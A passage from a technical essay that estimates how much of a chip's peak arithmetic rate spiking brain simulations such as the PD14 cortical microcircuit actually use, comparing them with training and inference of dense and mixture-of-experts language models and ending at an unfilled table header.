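The 15-byte figure depends on the implementation. PD14's ring buffers would take up about 19 megabytes, which fits in the H100's on-chip cache, so for this network only the 7 bytes of synapse data would have to come from main memory. That would double the ceiling. Storing weights in 16 bits would save another 2 bytes. Schöfmann and colleagues tried this and found that the network still behaved correctly but ran no faster, because the IPU handles data in 32-bit pieces. A program could also regenerate its connections at every step, as Izhikevich's large brain simulation did, and read almost no synapse data. This works for PD14, where the connections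 are random and don't change, but it wouldn't work for a copy of a particular brain, which has to preserve that brain's specific connections. General-purpose simulators often use more data, a few tens of bytes per synapse.

Updating neurons takes somewhat more arithmetic per byte of memory traffic than delivering spikes does, so a whole simulation has a higher intensity than spike delivery alone. In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) counted the operations and bytes by hand for a complete network of simple neurons and got 0.23 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, an H100 could still reach only about 1% of its ordinary peak.

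### Scattered addresses

The roofline assumes that the program uses every byte it fetches, but processors fetch memory in fixed blocks called cache lines, typically of 64 bytes. A program that needs one 4-byte slot also fetches the 60 bytes around it, which wastes bandwidth unless it needs some of them soon. After the addition, the whole block has to go back to memory. If the program soon needs nothing else in the target's block, a synaptic event therefore moves 7 + 64 + 64 = 135 bytes, nine times as many as in the calculation above, and its intensity drops to 0.007 FLOP per byte.

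Programmers can't simply store all the data a spike needs side by side in memory. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, explain why using NEST, a widely used simulator for ordinary processors. NEST stores all the synapses of one source neuron side by side, which works well because a spike activates all of them together. The target neurons can't be arranged this way, because each receives input from thousands of sources, and an order that suits one source is wrong for the others.

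A simulator spreads a large network over many processes (copies of the program that run in parallel, each with its share of the neurons). As the network and the number of processes grow, each process holds fewer of any given neuron's targets, eventually one or none, and every synapse access goes to an essentially random place in memory. Pronold and colleagues measured the effect by growing a network from 250,000 neurons on 2 processes to 128 million on 1,024, keeping the number of neurons and synapses on each process the same. In the original code, delivering spikes took 4.5 times as long on 1,024 processes as on 2, although each process did about the same number of additions.

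They then rearranged the code so that it reads the details of 16 synapses, starts fetching all 16 buffers, and only then does the 16 additions, which lets the waits overlap. A companion paper, *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), halved the number of instructions in the delivery phase by sorting the spikes first. In the old code, every thread read through every incoming spike and skipped the ones meant for other threads.

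With both changes, delivery took about half as long on 2 processes and about a third as long on 1,024. Total simulation time fell by 43% on 2 processes and 49% on 512. On 1,024 it fell by only 28%, because communication had become the most time-consuming part.

I find this result the most informative for anyone hoping to convert FLOPs into hardware requirements, because the network, the computer and the number of weights to add were the same before and after.

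An exchange rate measured with the old code would have been wrong by a factor of nearly two a year later. The gains also depended on the processor. Requesting the buffers in advance helped on an older Intel chip but slowed down small simulations on a newer one, which probably fetches them early by itself. Cremonesi and Schürmann had expected such fetching to be largely ineffective, because nobody can predict which synapses will be active next. But once a spike has arrived, the spike determines exactly which buffers the program will need.

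### One addition at a time

Processors reach their peak by doing the same operation on many numbers at once. Cremonesi and colleagues work out the peak of one core of an Intel Skylake server processor like this:

2.3 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 8 numbers × 2 operations × 2 units = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

The 2 operations are a multiplication and an addition, which the core can do in a single instruction. Spike delivery requires no multiplication. Schöfmann and colleagues also could not group its additions, because the address for each one is known only when the program reads the synapse. A core that does one addition per cycle runs at 1/32 of its peak, or about 3%, even with infinitely fast memory.

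Even one addition per cycle is optimistic. In *SpikeStream*, Manoni, Scheffler and colleagues (2025) found that only one of the eight instructions in a spiking image classifier's innermost loop did useful arithmetic. The other seven calculated addresses, loaded data and kept the loop going. The arithmetic units were busy only 9% of the time, and slow main memory was not the cause, because the weights were already in fast memory next to the cores. In a simulation of the chip, circuits that automatically generate the addresses raised this share to 52%.

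The matrix units, which supply most of a modern GPU's advertised peak, are even harder to use. They multiply full tables of numbers, and according to Aizaz, Knight and Nowotny (2025), in *FeNN*, they don't support the operations that spiking simulation needs at low precision. A programmer could still force the problem into the right shape by storing a weight for every pair of neurons, as in Date and colleagues' dense mode. For PD14, this table would have about 6 billion entries, of which about 95% would be zeros. At 2 bytes per entry, an H100 would need 3.6 milliseconds just to read it, for every 0.1-millisecond step. The matrix units would report plenty of FLOPs, but only about one multiplication in 62,000 would correspond to a spike arriving at a real synapse. (Dense networks avoid this problem mainly by using each weight many times once they have fetched it.)

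Cores also wait for each other. Schöfmann and colleagues spread PD14 over 35,328 threads on four IPUs, which leaves each thread with an average of only 2.7 synaptic events per step. With so few events, chance makes the load very uneven. They estimate that the busiest thread in their fastest arrangement has about 18 events. No thread can start the next phase until that one finishes, so the average thread spends roughly 85% of the delivery loop with nothing to deliver.

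### Delays that don't depend on the amount of work

A GPU program consists of separate routines called kernels, and starting each one takes a fixed amount of time. Spiking simulators usually start several per step, because the cores have to finish one phase before any of them begins the next. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of PD14 simulations, cites a minimum of 2.5 microseconds per launch on one Nvidia system. The GPU simulator GeNN launches four kernels for each 100-microsecond step of simulated time, so the launches alone take at least 10 microseconds per step. GeNN therefore can't run PD14 more than about ten times faster than real time, however quickly the GPU does everything else.

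One step of PD14 requires about 480,000 FLOPs by the estimates above, which an H100 at its ordinary peak would finish in about 7 nanoseconds. The ten microseconds spent on launches would therefore be enough to keep utilisation below 0.1%. This is partly because PD14 is small. A network a hundred times larger would have a hundred times as much work after each launch, and memory would then matter more than launches.

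Larger networks may need several computers, though, and messages between computers add delays that a faster processor does not shorten. Many researchers would like to simulate PD14 a hundred times faster than biology, which leaves 1 microsecond per step. Senk and colleagues point out that a message takes about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern InfiniBand network, the kind found in many supercomputers, and about 5 microseconds to cross an older one.

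Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that network latency becomes the main bottleneck on large clusters for every type of neuron they studied, and that network bandwidth never does. The messages are short but numerous, and in their model the delay grows in proportion to the number of processes that exchange spikes. Past some point, adding computers makes the simulation slower. For example, Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation of PD14 ran more slowly on eight IPUs than on four.

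### Do more detailed neurons keep the arithmetic busy?

Simulating a neuron with many compartments and ion channels takes far more arithmetic than simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron, so it might use a processor's arithmetic units much better. Cremonesi and Schürmann tested this by comparing three published models. The Brunel model has simple integrate-and-fire neurons. The Reconstructed model, based on rat cortex, includes each neuron's branches and the ion channels along them. The Simplified model replaces those branching neurons with point neurons but keeps the more complicated synapses. The last column applies the roofline formula to their processor, an 18-core Skylake with a peak of 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 1.05 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

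| Model | FLOPs per neuron per simulated second | Data moved | FLOP per byte | Ceiling as a share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunel | 2.3 × 10⁵ | 1 MB | 0.23 | 1.8% |
| Simplified | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 130 MB | 0.13 | 1.0% |
| Reconstructed | 8.5 × 10⁹ | 31,000 MB | 0.27 | 2.1% |

The most detailed neuron model needs about 37,000 times as many FLOPs as the simplest one, but it also moves about 31,000 times as much data. Cremonesi and Schürmann suggest that FLOPs and data rise together because all three models solve similar equations and the detailed model has more of them. If the data has to come from main memory at every step, a few cores use up nearly all the memory bandwidth in all three models, and the remaining cores add little.

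Simulators can reduce this traffic by advancing one neuron several steps while its data is still in the cache, before moving to the next neuron. They can do this only until the next exchange of spikes. The Simplified model, like PD14, exchanges spikes after every step, so this method gains nothing. It doesn't help with spike delivery either, because the spikes arrive in no useful order.

Arithmetic does limit speed in some parts of a detailed simulation. For each ion channel, the program calculates the current through it and updates how far open it is. Cremonesi and colleagues timed these two steps separately on a single Skylake core. Calculating the current takes only a few additions and multiplications. For one type of channel, this step involved 136 bytes of data and took about twice as long when the data was in main memory (15.6 cycles) as in a nearby cache (7.6 cycles). Updating the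 opening of another type took three exponentials and up to eight divisions. This needed about 19 cycles wherever the data was, because the core was busy calculating the whole time.

That result is for one core with the memory to itself. When all 18 cores ran together and shared the bandwidth, memory limited the speed of even these calculations if they used the processor's widest instructions. Memory did not limit them on an older Intel processor with slower arithmetic. For the whole Reconstructed model, with all the cores in use, Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that memory bandwidth accounts for about 60% of the running time. Arithmetic, exponentials and transfers between caches account for most of the rest.

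Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that arithmetic would be the main limit for all three models if their data fitted in the smallest and fastest cache. The Brunel model would then run 34 times faster than from main memory. The Reconstructed model would run only 2.4 times faster, because it already spends much of its time on arithmetic. But one of its neurons takes up 2.9 megabytes, more than that cache can hold, so this scenario is hypothetical.

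A simulation limited by arithmetic can also run well below the chip's peak. A division counts as one FLOP but takes a Skylake core about two cycles, enough time for 64 additions and multiplications.

The type of neuron also affects how much the running time depends on activity. Delivering spikes takes most of the running time in the Brunel model, so at high activity, doubling the firing rate roughly doubles the running time. The running time of the Reconstructed model hardly changes, because the simulation updates every channel and synapse at each step regardless of activity, and delivering spikes rarely takes more than a tenth of the total.

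Peak FLOP/s is a poor predictor of simulation speed, even for detailed neurons. Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues ran the same simulation on the Skylake processor and on an Intel processor from about five years earlier. The Skylake processor had 7.5 times the peak FLOP/s but only 2.6 times the memory bandwidth, and it ran the simulation about 3 times faster.

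## When do dense networks use their hardware well?

A dense network can keep a chip's arithmetic units busy by using each number many times after loading it from memory. Published training runs reach between about 8% and 56% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. When the same kind of network generates text for one person, memory bandwidth limits it to less than 1% of peak, which is closer to a spiking simulation than to training.

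### Why large matrices reuse their numbers

Suppose a program multiplies two tables of n × n numbers. The result has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the whole job takes 2n³ FLOPs. But there are only 3n² numbers to move, counting both inputs and the result. At 2 bytes per number:

arithmetic intensity = 2n³ / 6n² = n/3 FLOP per byte

With n = 30 this is 10 FLOPs per byte, and with n = 3,000 it is 1,000. The H100's matrix units need about 300, so memory stops being the limit once the tables are about 900 numbers wide.

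The formula assumes that the chip reads each number from memory only once. But large tables don't fit next to the arithmetic units, so programs compute the result in square tiles. To fill a tile of b × b entries, the chip reads b rows of one table and b columns of the other and uses each number b times, which gives b/2 FLOP per byte. Tiles 600 numbers wide are therefore enough, since they give 300 FLOP per byte.

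Real chips come close to this ideal. *LLMQ* (2025) describes a test that multiplied two tables, each 16,384 numbers wide. An Nvidia L40S reached about three-quarters of its advertised peak, and an RTX 4090 reached 103% of its own, presumably because it ran at a higher clock speed than the one used to calculate that peak.

Spike delivery has no equivalent of n. A synaptic weight is used in one addition each time a spike arrives, and making the network larger adds weights without using any of them more often. On the spiking processor that Aizaz and colleagues built, the spike-handling code runs three vector memory instructions for every vector arithmetic instruction.

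### Utilisation in training

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As in a single dense layer, each weight costs about 2 FLOPs, so a network with N weights does about 2N FLOPs per token to make a prediction. In training, the program then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes about 4N more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the usual figure of 6N FLOPs per token this way. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use it to define utilisation:

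utilisation = (6N × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The count includes only operations that the model mathematically requires. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, but the count excludes this extra arithmetic.

Developers' own papers give a wide range of values for hardware utilization. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models on filtered data, *Mecellem Models* (2026) trained models for Turkish law, and *Neurograf v1* (2026) trained a family of Romanian models. The largest run is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the company Reflection.

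| Training run | Weights | Chips | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | – | 128 H100s | 56% |
| *Neurograf v1*, smallest | 160 million | 4 H100s | 12% |
| *Neurograf v1*, middle sizes | 1.5 and 3.2 billion | 4 H100s | about 51% |
| *Neurograf v1*, largest | 6 billion | 4 H100s | 42% |
| *Mecellem Models* | 1.7 billion | up to 400 H100s | about 20% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 501 billion, of which 23 billion per token | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |

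The smallest Neurograf model, like the cortical microcircuit on a GPU, has too little work to outweigh the fixed overheads. Large runs lose time coordinating many chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, exchanging weights and gradients takes about 10–15% of the time at 64 GPUs, and splitting the layers among four groups of chips leaves them idle for another 15–25%. It recommends aiming for more than 40% utilization, and several of these runs fell far below that.

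Stoppages reduce the useful total further. Beam's main training run lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that counted towards the final model. Multiplying this by the average utilisation of 18%, which includes slow periods after restarts, gives about 14% of peak over the whole run.

Even these percentages depend on counting conventions. Nvidia's advertised peak for a rack of 72 GB200 chips is for "sparse" work, in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the dense peak instead, which is half as high, so its utilisation figure is doubled. It also counts the arithmetic of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention makes up 22% of the total for its model of 8 billion weights and texts of 8,192 tokens. Reflection leaves attention out, which made a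 difference of only about 2% in Beam's main run. Beam's utilisation was 7.7% in a later stage with texts of up to 512,000 tokens, but this figure probably understates what the chips did, because attention takes a larger share of the work in long texts.

A higher peak doesn't guarantee more useful work either, even for dense networks. Each of Beam's chips ran at 21% of its 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. The H100s that trained the *Deep Ignorance* models did 5.6 × 10¹⁴ each, though their peak is less than half as high. The models and clusters were very different, so this isn't a fair test of the chips.

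### One user, ten users, a thousand users

The counterpart of a running emulation is a trained network in use. A language model must finish each token before it can start the next. To write a token for one user, the chip reads every weight the model uses and does 2 FLOPs with each. If a weight is 2 bytes, the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte, however large the matrix is. The chip is multiplying the matrix by a single list of numbers, whereas the reuse in the previous calculation came from having many lists.

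Serving several users together brings the reuse back. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, a batch of B users needs 2Bn² FLOPs. The chip reads 2n² bytes of weights and moves 4Bn bytes of inputs and results, so

arithmetic intensity = B / (1 + 2B/n)

The table applies this to a layer with n = 4,096 on an H100.

| Users in the batch | FLOPs per byte | Ceiling as a share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
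| 10 | 10 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 670 | 100% |

With one user, a dense network is memory-bound, as spike delivery is, but its maximum utilization of the arithmetic circuits is still about 15 times the 0.02% maximum for spikes. Arithmetic replaces memory as the limit at about 350 users.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B, a conventional language model, on eight Nvidia A100s as a baseline for their own model. Reading a prompt of 128,000 tokens took 4.96 seconds, or 0.04 milliseconds per token. Writing the answer took 6.3 milliseconds per token, about 160 times as long. Reading is faster because all the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chips can process them together and use each weight many times.

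The number of operations can't explain this difference. By a rough count that includes attention, writing a token takes less than twice as many FLOPs as reading one. The times imply that the chips ran at nearly half their peak while reading and at about 0.5% of it while writing. So utilisation can differ by a factor of almost 100 for the same trained network.

Memory also limits batching. To calculate attention, the model stores a record of each conversation, and this record grows with every token. Unlike the weights, these records can't be shared between users. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Pan and colleagues could fit only 24 simultaneous conversations into the 640 gigabytes of memory on their eight chips. A batch of 1,000 is realistic only when conversations are much shorter or the machine is much larger.

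### Networks that use only some of their weights

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers of such a model, the weights form separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Beam uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion weights per token and leaves the other 95% idle.

For one user, using only some of the experts for each token reduces the FLOPs and the bytes together, so the model writes faster but the intensity stays at 1 FLOP per byte. For a batch, it reduces reuse, because different tokens need different experts. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose expert layers send each token to one of 16 selectable experts and to one expert that all tokens share. If tokens are assigned at random, a batch of 10 uses each selectable expert it loads only 1.3 times on average, and a batch of 1,000 uses each about 60 times.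 To reach the H100's balance of 300 FLOPs per byte, the batch would need nearly 5,000 tokens.

Training easily supplies that many tokens, and Beam's utilisation of 21% is about the same as that of the fully dense models in *Mecellem Models*. Utilisation depends on how often the chip uses a weight after fetching it. A network that leaves 95% of its weights idle can therefore still use the chip fairly well, even though a network that uses all of them can waste more than 99% of the chip's capacity.

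Sparser models need extra communication, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. Sarkar and colleagues show that ignoring this communication leads to the wrong design. They predicted the error that many possible models would reach with a fixed budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ training FLOPs. The predicted error kept falling as they made the model sparser, up to the limit of their data, where 98.5% of the weights were idle for any given token. They then replaced the FLOP budget with a time budget of five days on four servers with Nvidia B200 GPUs. Models with more than 96% of their weights idle couldn't complete the planned number of FLOPs in that time, and the best choice was a less sparse model. In further training runs with models of up to 250 billion weights, the ranking of designs reversed when they measured training in hardware time instead of FLOPs, so operation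 counts can rank even two language models wrongly.

### Could copies of one emulation share their connections?

If batching helps dense networks use their hardware well, it might also help emulations. If someone ran 1,000 copies of the same emulated brain, each doing something different, the copies could share one stored set of connections as long as their synaptic weights were equal. So far, people have argued about how much this would help but haven't measured it.

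A simulator reads a neuron's outgoing synapses only when that neuron spikes. One reading can therefore serve only the copies in which the same neuron spikes at the same time. Let p be the chance that a given neuron spikes in one step, and suppose that the B copies spike independently. The average number of copies served per reading is

B × p / (1 − (1 − p)^B)

At 1 spike per second, p is 0.001 for steps of 1 millisecond and 0.0001 for steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

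| Copies | Copies served per reading, 1 ms steps | Copies served per reading, 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.6 |

A dense network serving 1,000 users uses each weight 1,000 times per reading, while the emulation, running 1,000 copies, uses it between one and two times. A programmer could raise the emulation's figure by collecting spikes over a longer interval. If a connection has a delay of 10 milliseconds, its spikes can wait nearly that long, and 1,000 copies would then get about 10 uses per reading. Short connections don't leave enough time for this.

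The copies also can't share all their data, because each needs its own input buffers. In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulator, a synaptic event moves 15 bytes, 8 of which belong to the receiving neuron's input buffer. Even with unlimited reuse of the other 7 bytes, the intensity would only rise from 0.07 to 0.125 FLOP per byte, unless the buffers stayed in fast on-chip memory.

The program could instead run all 1,000 copies in dense mode, as one large matrix multiplication per step. The GPU would reach very high utilisation, but 999 out of 1,000 operations would be multiplications by zero.

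Sharing synapses between copies would still save memory capacity, which may matter more than the reduction in traffic. An H100 with 80 gigabytes can hold about 11 billion synapses at 7 bytes each. At 1 spike per second, one copy running in real time would use about a twentieth of the chip's bandwidth, so up to 20 copies might share the stored synapses before bandwidth ran out. If every buffer access moved two full 64-byte cache lines, the limit would drop to about two copies.

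Learning removes most of this benefit, because copies that have different experiences develop different weights, and each copy has to store its own. They could still share the list of which neurons connect to which, if learning doesn't add or remove synapses. Language models usually avoid the problem because their weights stay fixed while they serve users. An emulation with fixed weights would lack one of the main ways brains are thought to form lasting memories.

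### When it pays to fill in the zeros

Dense mode wastes operations on synapses that don't exist, but it performs each operation more efficiently than sparse mode. Date and colleagues measured this trade-off by running random networks of several sizes in both modes on a server processor, for 100 steps each.

| Share of possible synapses that exist | 1,000 neurons, sparse | 1,000 neurons, dense | 10,000 neurons, sparse | 10,000 neurons, dense |
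|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.17 s | 0.85 s | 3.9 s | 179 s |
| 0.1% | 0.23 s | 0.82 s | 6.7 s | 176 s |
| 1% | 0.40 s | 0.95 s | 23 s | 184 s |
| 10% | about 1.7 s | about 1.7 s | 200 s | 273 s |
| 100% | 9.8 s | 3.2 s | 2,140 s | 508 s |

With 1,000 neurons, the two modes performed equally well when about 10% of the possible synapses existed. With 10,000 neurons, the break-even point was somewhere above 10%. With 10 or 100 neurons, the dense mode performed better at every level of connectivity, because the calculation was so short that overheads determined the result.

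In the top row, the dense mode handles 10,000 times as many weights as the sparse mode, but it took only 5 times as long with 1,000 neurons and 45 times as long with 10,000. Counting stored weights therefore overstates the slowdown from filling in zeros by a factor of about 2,000 for the smaller network and about 220 for the larger one.

These break-even points probably don't apply to simulations without learning. Learning was switched on in this test. In a separate comparison that doesn't seem to have included it, the dense mode needed only 7.2 seconds for 10,000 fully connected neurons, so most of the 508 seconds in the table were probably spent adjusting weights.

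We can estimate from memory traffic alone when a full matrix would move less data than an event-driven program on an H100. A full matrix moves 2 bytes per possible synapse at every step, while an event-driven program moves 15 bytes per event (one spike crossing one synapse). The full matrix therefore moves less data only if more than 13% of all possible synapses carry a spike in the same step, or more than 1.5% if each event moves 135 bytes. In the cortical microcircuit benchmark, about 0.0016% do. A full matrix is infeasible for a whole human brain because it would need about 7 × 10²¹ entries, one for every pair of the brain's 86 billion neurons. It might still move less data for small groups of neurons that are densely connected and very active.

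### Spiking language models on ordinary GPUs

The SpikingBrain models, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and its partners, appear to combine spiking and dense computation. The team converts existing language models into versions that can pass spikes between layers. The 2025 release had models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, and the 2026 release was built around a model with 5 billion.

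Their spikes encode numbers. In the 2025 version, the program divides each layer input by a threshold and rounds to a whole number. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 1.6 becomes 3. Special hardware could send this number as a short series of spikes, one for each 1 in its binary form, so 3 (binary 011) would take two spikes. The model has no leaking membranes, and its time steps exist only for sending the number.

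On a GPU, the program skips the spikes and uses the whole numbers in an ordinary matrix multiplication. Pan and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that GPUs "cannot fully exploit" the advantages of sparse, event-driven signals, because the chips run on a fixed clock even when there is nothing to do. They trained the 7-billion-weight model at 23.4% of peak on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX and at 25.8% on Nvidia A800s. Those figures are typical of conventional language models, as expected, because the training used conventional arithmetic.

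Both releases report large speed-ups, but these come mainly from a form of attention that needs less computation. With a prompt of a million tokens, the 2025 model produced its first token 26.5 times sooner than a conventional model. The 2026 model was 10 times faster than Qwen3-4B at 4 million tokens, but at 128,000 tokens it took 9.0 milliseconds to write each further token, while Qwen3-4B took 6.3. The team also made a GPU version of the 2026 model that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers and no spikes. It was 2.5 times as fast as the 16-bit version in one test but only 3% faster in another.

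The evidence that spikes themselves save energy comes from calculations and circuit simulations. In 2025, Pan and colleagues estimated, under assumptions they describe as idealised, that spikes would use 97.7% less energy for arithmetic than 16-bit multiplication. They multiplied an average of 1.13 spikes per value by the energy of one 8-bit addition, and left out the energy needed to fetch the weights. In 2026, Pan and colleagues simulated a circuit design for spikes that used about 47% less power than their design for ordinary 8-bit multiplication.

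We can't learn much about emulating a brain from either result, because the SpikingBrain models are far more active than a brain. An event-driven chip can avoid fetching a weight only if the value that weight multiplies produces no spikes. In the 7-billion-weight model, that was true of 18.4% of the values, so the chip would still fetch more than four-fifths of the weights for every token. In a brain whose neurons average 1 spike per second, 99.9% of the neurons are silent in any given millisecond.

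## How fast do measured simulations run, and on what share of peak?

The fastest published simulation of the cortical microcircuit benchmark (PD14) runs 22.7 times faster than real time. It uses four Graphcore IPUs, and its useful arithmetic amounts to about 0.05% of their peak FLOP/s. The fastest run on a graphics card reaches about 0.03% of peak. Adding peak FLOP/s doesn't reliably make the simulation faster, since it ran about a third slower on eight IPUs than on four.

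### A square millimetre of cortex

Potjans and Diesmann based PD14 on about a dozen experimental studies. Its neurons form eight populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory in each of four cortical layers. For every pair of populations, the model gives the probability that a neuron in one connects to a neuron in the other, and the simulator draws synapses at random to match these probabilities. The model represents input from the rest of the brain as either random spikes or a constant current, which takes less computation.

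PD14 became the standard test largely because of its synaptic density. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, point out that each neuron in the model already receives about half as many synapses as a real cortical neuron. A larger model needs more neurons but not many more synapses on each. In 2014, simulating one second of PD14 took several minutes.

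Two correct simulators won't produce the same spikes, because each draws its connections and starting voltages at random. The accuracy test therefore compares statistics with those from a trusted simulator, usually NEST. The statistics are how often the neurons in each population fire, how regular the gaps between their spikes are, and how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons is correlated. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of biological time for this test and at least 10 seconds for measuring speed, after discarding the first half second. Van Albada and colleagues found that two simulators disagreed about as much as two NEST runs with different random seeds.

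A simulator can pass this test without getting every synapse right. Senk and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing all the weights drawn from one distribution with their average left the correlations unchanged. That may be acceptable for studying a generic piece of cortex, but the individual weights presumably matter for emulating a particular brain, and the test doesn't show whether a simulator has preserved them.

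### Measuring speed and energy

The real-time factor is the wall-clock time a simulation takes divided by the biological time it covers. At a factor of 0.25, a second of biological time takes a quarter of a second to simulate, so the simulation runs four times faster than real time.

Energy per synaptic event is the energy a simulation uses divided by the number of synaptic events it delivers. In Schöfmann and colleagues' fastest runs, for example, 15 minutes of biological time took about 40 seconds. The four IPUs used 11,362 joules, and the network fired 222.6 million spikes, each of which reached 3,880 synapses on average:

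11,362 J / (2.226 × 10⁸ × 3,880) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ J, or 13 nanojoules (nJ)

Both measures leave out the time and energy needed to build the network. On the IPUs, building the main lookup table took 130 seconds, more than three times as long as the simulation, although later runs can reuse the table.

### Results from 2018 to 2026

The table includes SpiNNaker, a machine made of many small, low-power processor cores and designed for spiking networks. It also includes FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture.

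| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per event (nJ) | What the power figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 Intel CPUs | 2.47 | 9,900 | Compute nodes |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 5,900 | Whole rack |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 GPU | 1.84 | 470 | Whole computer, partly estimated |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.00 | 600 | Whole system |
| 2021 | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPU | 1.06 | 250 | Whole computer |
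| 2022 | 4 AMD CPUs | 0.53 | 480 | Compute nodes |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 284 | Not stated |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 74 | Whole computer, estimated |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 48 | Boards, including memory |
| 2024 | 1 Intel Agilex 7 FPGA | 0.79 | 21 | Device without host computer |
| April 2026 | 2 AMD Alveo U55C FPGAs | 0.83 | 73 | Boards |
| October 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 13 | Chips only |

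The energy column is less reliable than the speed column because the studies measured power at different points. *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) includes the memory and other components on its FPGA boards, while Schöfmann and colleagues counted only the IPUs. The IPUs' energy per event is 3.6 times lower, partly because the two teams measured different components. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024) reports just under 21 nJ for the Agilex chip, and an estimate for the chip's logic alone is 9 nJ. In the 2018 SpiNNaker test, the network switch, cooling and power supply used half of the power.

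Published tables also give different figures for the same runs. Van Albada and colleagues report 5.9 microjoules (5,900 nJ) per event for SpiNNaker, but Senk and colleagues list 4.4 microjoules, which the original paper gives as a result for NEST. For IBM's machine, *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) lists 783 nJ, while Senk and colleagues list 284 nJ. The higher figure probably comes from worst-case estimates based on data sheets, which Senk and colleagues replaced by revisiting the original set-up.

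These uncertainties are small compared with the overall improvement. The best real-time factor fell from 1.84 in 2018 to 0.044 in 2026, a 42-fold gain in speed. Energy per event fell by a factor of tens to hundreds, depending on the starting point.

SpiNNaker's improvement came mostly from software. The 2018 version could run PD14 no faster than one-twentieth of real time. In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) reached real time with the same type of chip and twice as many boards. They divided the processing of spikes among the cores differently and chose starting voltages that avoided a burst of spikes in the first step. Energy per event fell about tenfold.

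SpiNNaker's cores have no floating-point circuits and use fixed-point numbers, which store a set number of digits after the point. SpiNNaker's peak in FLOP/s is therefore zero, but in 2019 it ran PD14 faster than any GPU had up to then.

Van Albada and colleagues also estimated that, for a network like PD14, SpiNNaker's cores use 200,000 clock cycles per simulated millisecond to update neurons and 1,800,000 to process synapses. Processing synapses therefore takes 90% of these cycles, although updating neurons involves most of the arithmetic.

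### The share of peak on a graphics card

To calculate utilisation, we need to know how much arithmetic PD14 requires. With 77,169 neurons, 3.2 spikes per second and 3,880 synapses for each, and 10,000 steps per simulated second, the totals for one simulated second are

synaptic events: 77,169 × 3.2 × 3,880 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁸

neuron updates: 77,169 × 10,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10⁸

A synaptic event takes 1 FLOP, to add the weight. The equations that Lindqvist and Podobas give for a neuron update take about 8. Updating the voltage requires two multiplications and an addition. The incoming current fades, which is one multiplication, then receives the weights that have just arrived and the input from outside the circuit, which takes another multiplication and two additions. The last operation compares the voltage with the threshold. The total is

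9.6 × 10⁸ + 8 × 7.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 7.1 × 10⁹ FLOPs per simulated second

The fastest GPU result comes from Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*. They ran PD14 on an RTX 4090 with the simulator GeNN, at a real-time factor of 0.272. The card therefore did 7.1 × 10⁹ / 0.272 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ useful FLOP/s. It has 16,384 cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 2.52 billion cycles per second:

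peak = 16,384 × 2 × 2.52 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

utilisation = 2.6 × 10¹⁰ / 8.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 0.03%

The conclusion doesn't depend much on how many FLOPs a neuron update takes. With Izhikevich's lowest figure of 5 FLOPs, utilisation would be 0.02%. The count of 8 leaves out the random input that GeNN generates for every neuron at every step, but even a very generous 100 FLOPs per update would bring utilisation to only about 0.35%.

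Golosio and colleagues also ran another simulator, NEST GPU, on four cards. The software and network were the same each time, so differences in speed must come from the hardware. The table shows their results with constant input, and the last column uses the same FLOP count as above.

| GPU | Clock (MHz) | Peak FLOP/s | Time for 10 simulated seconds | Share of peak |
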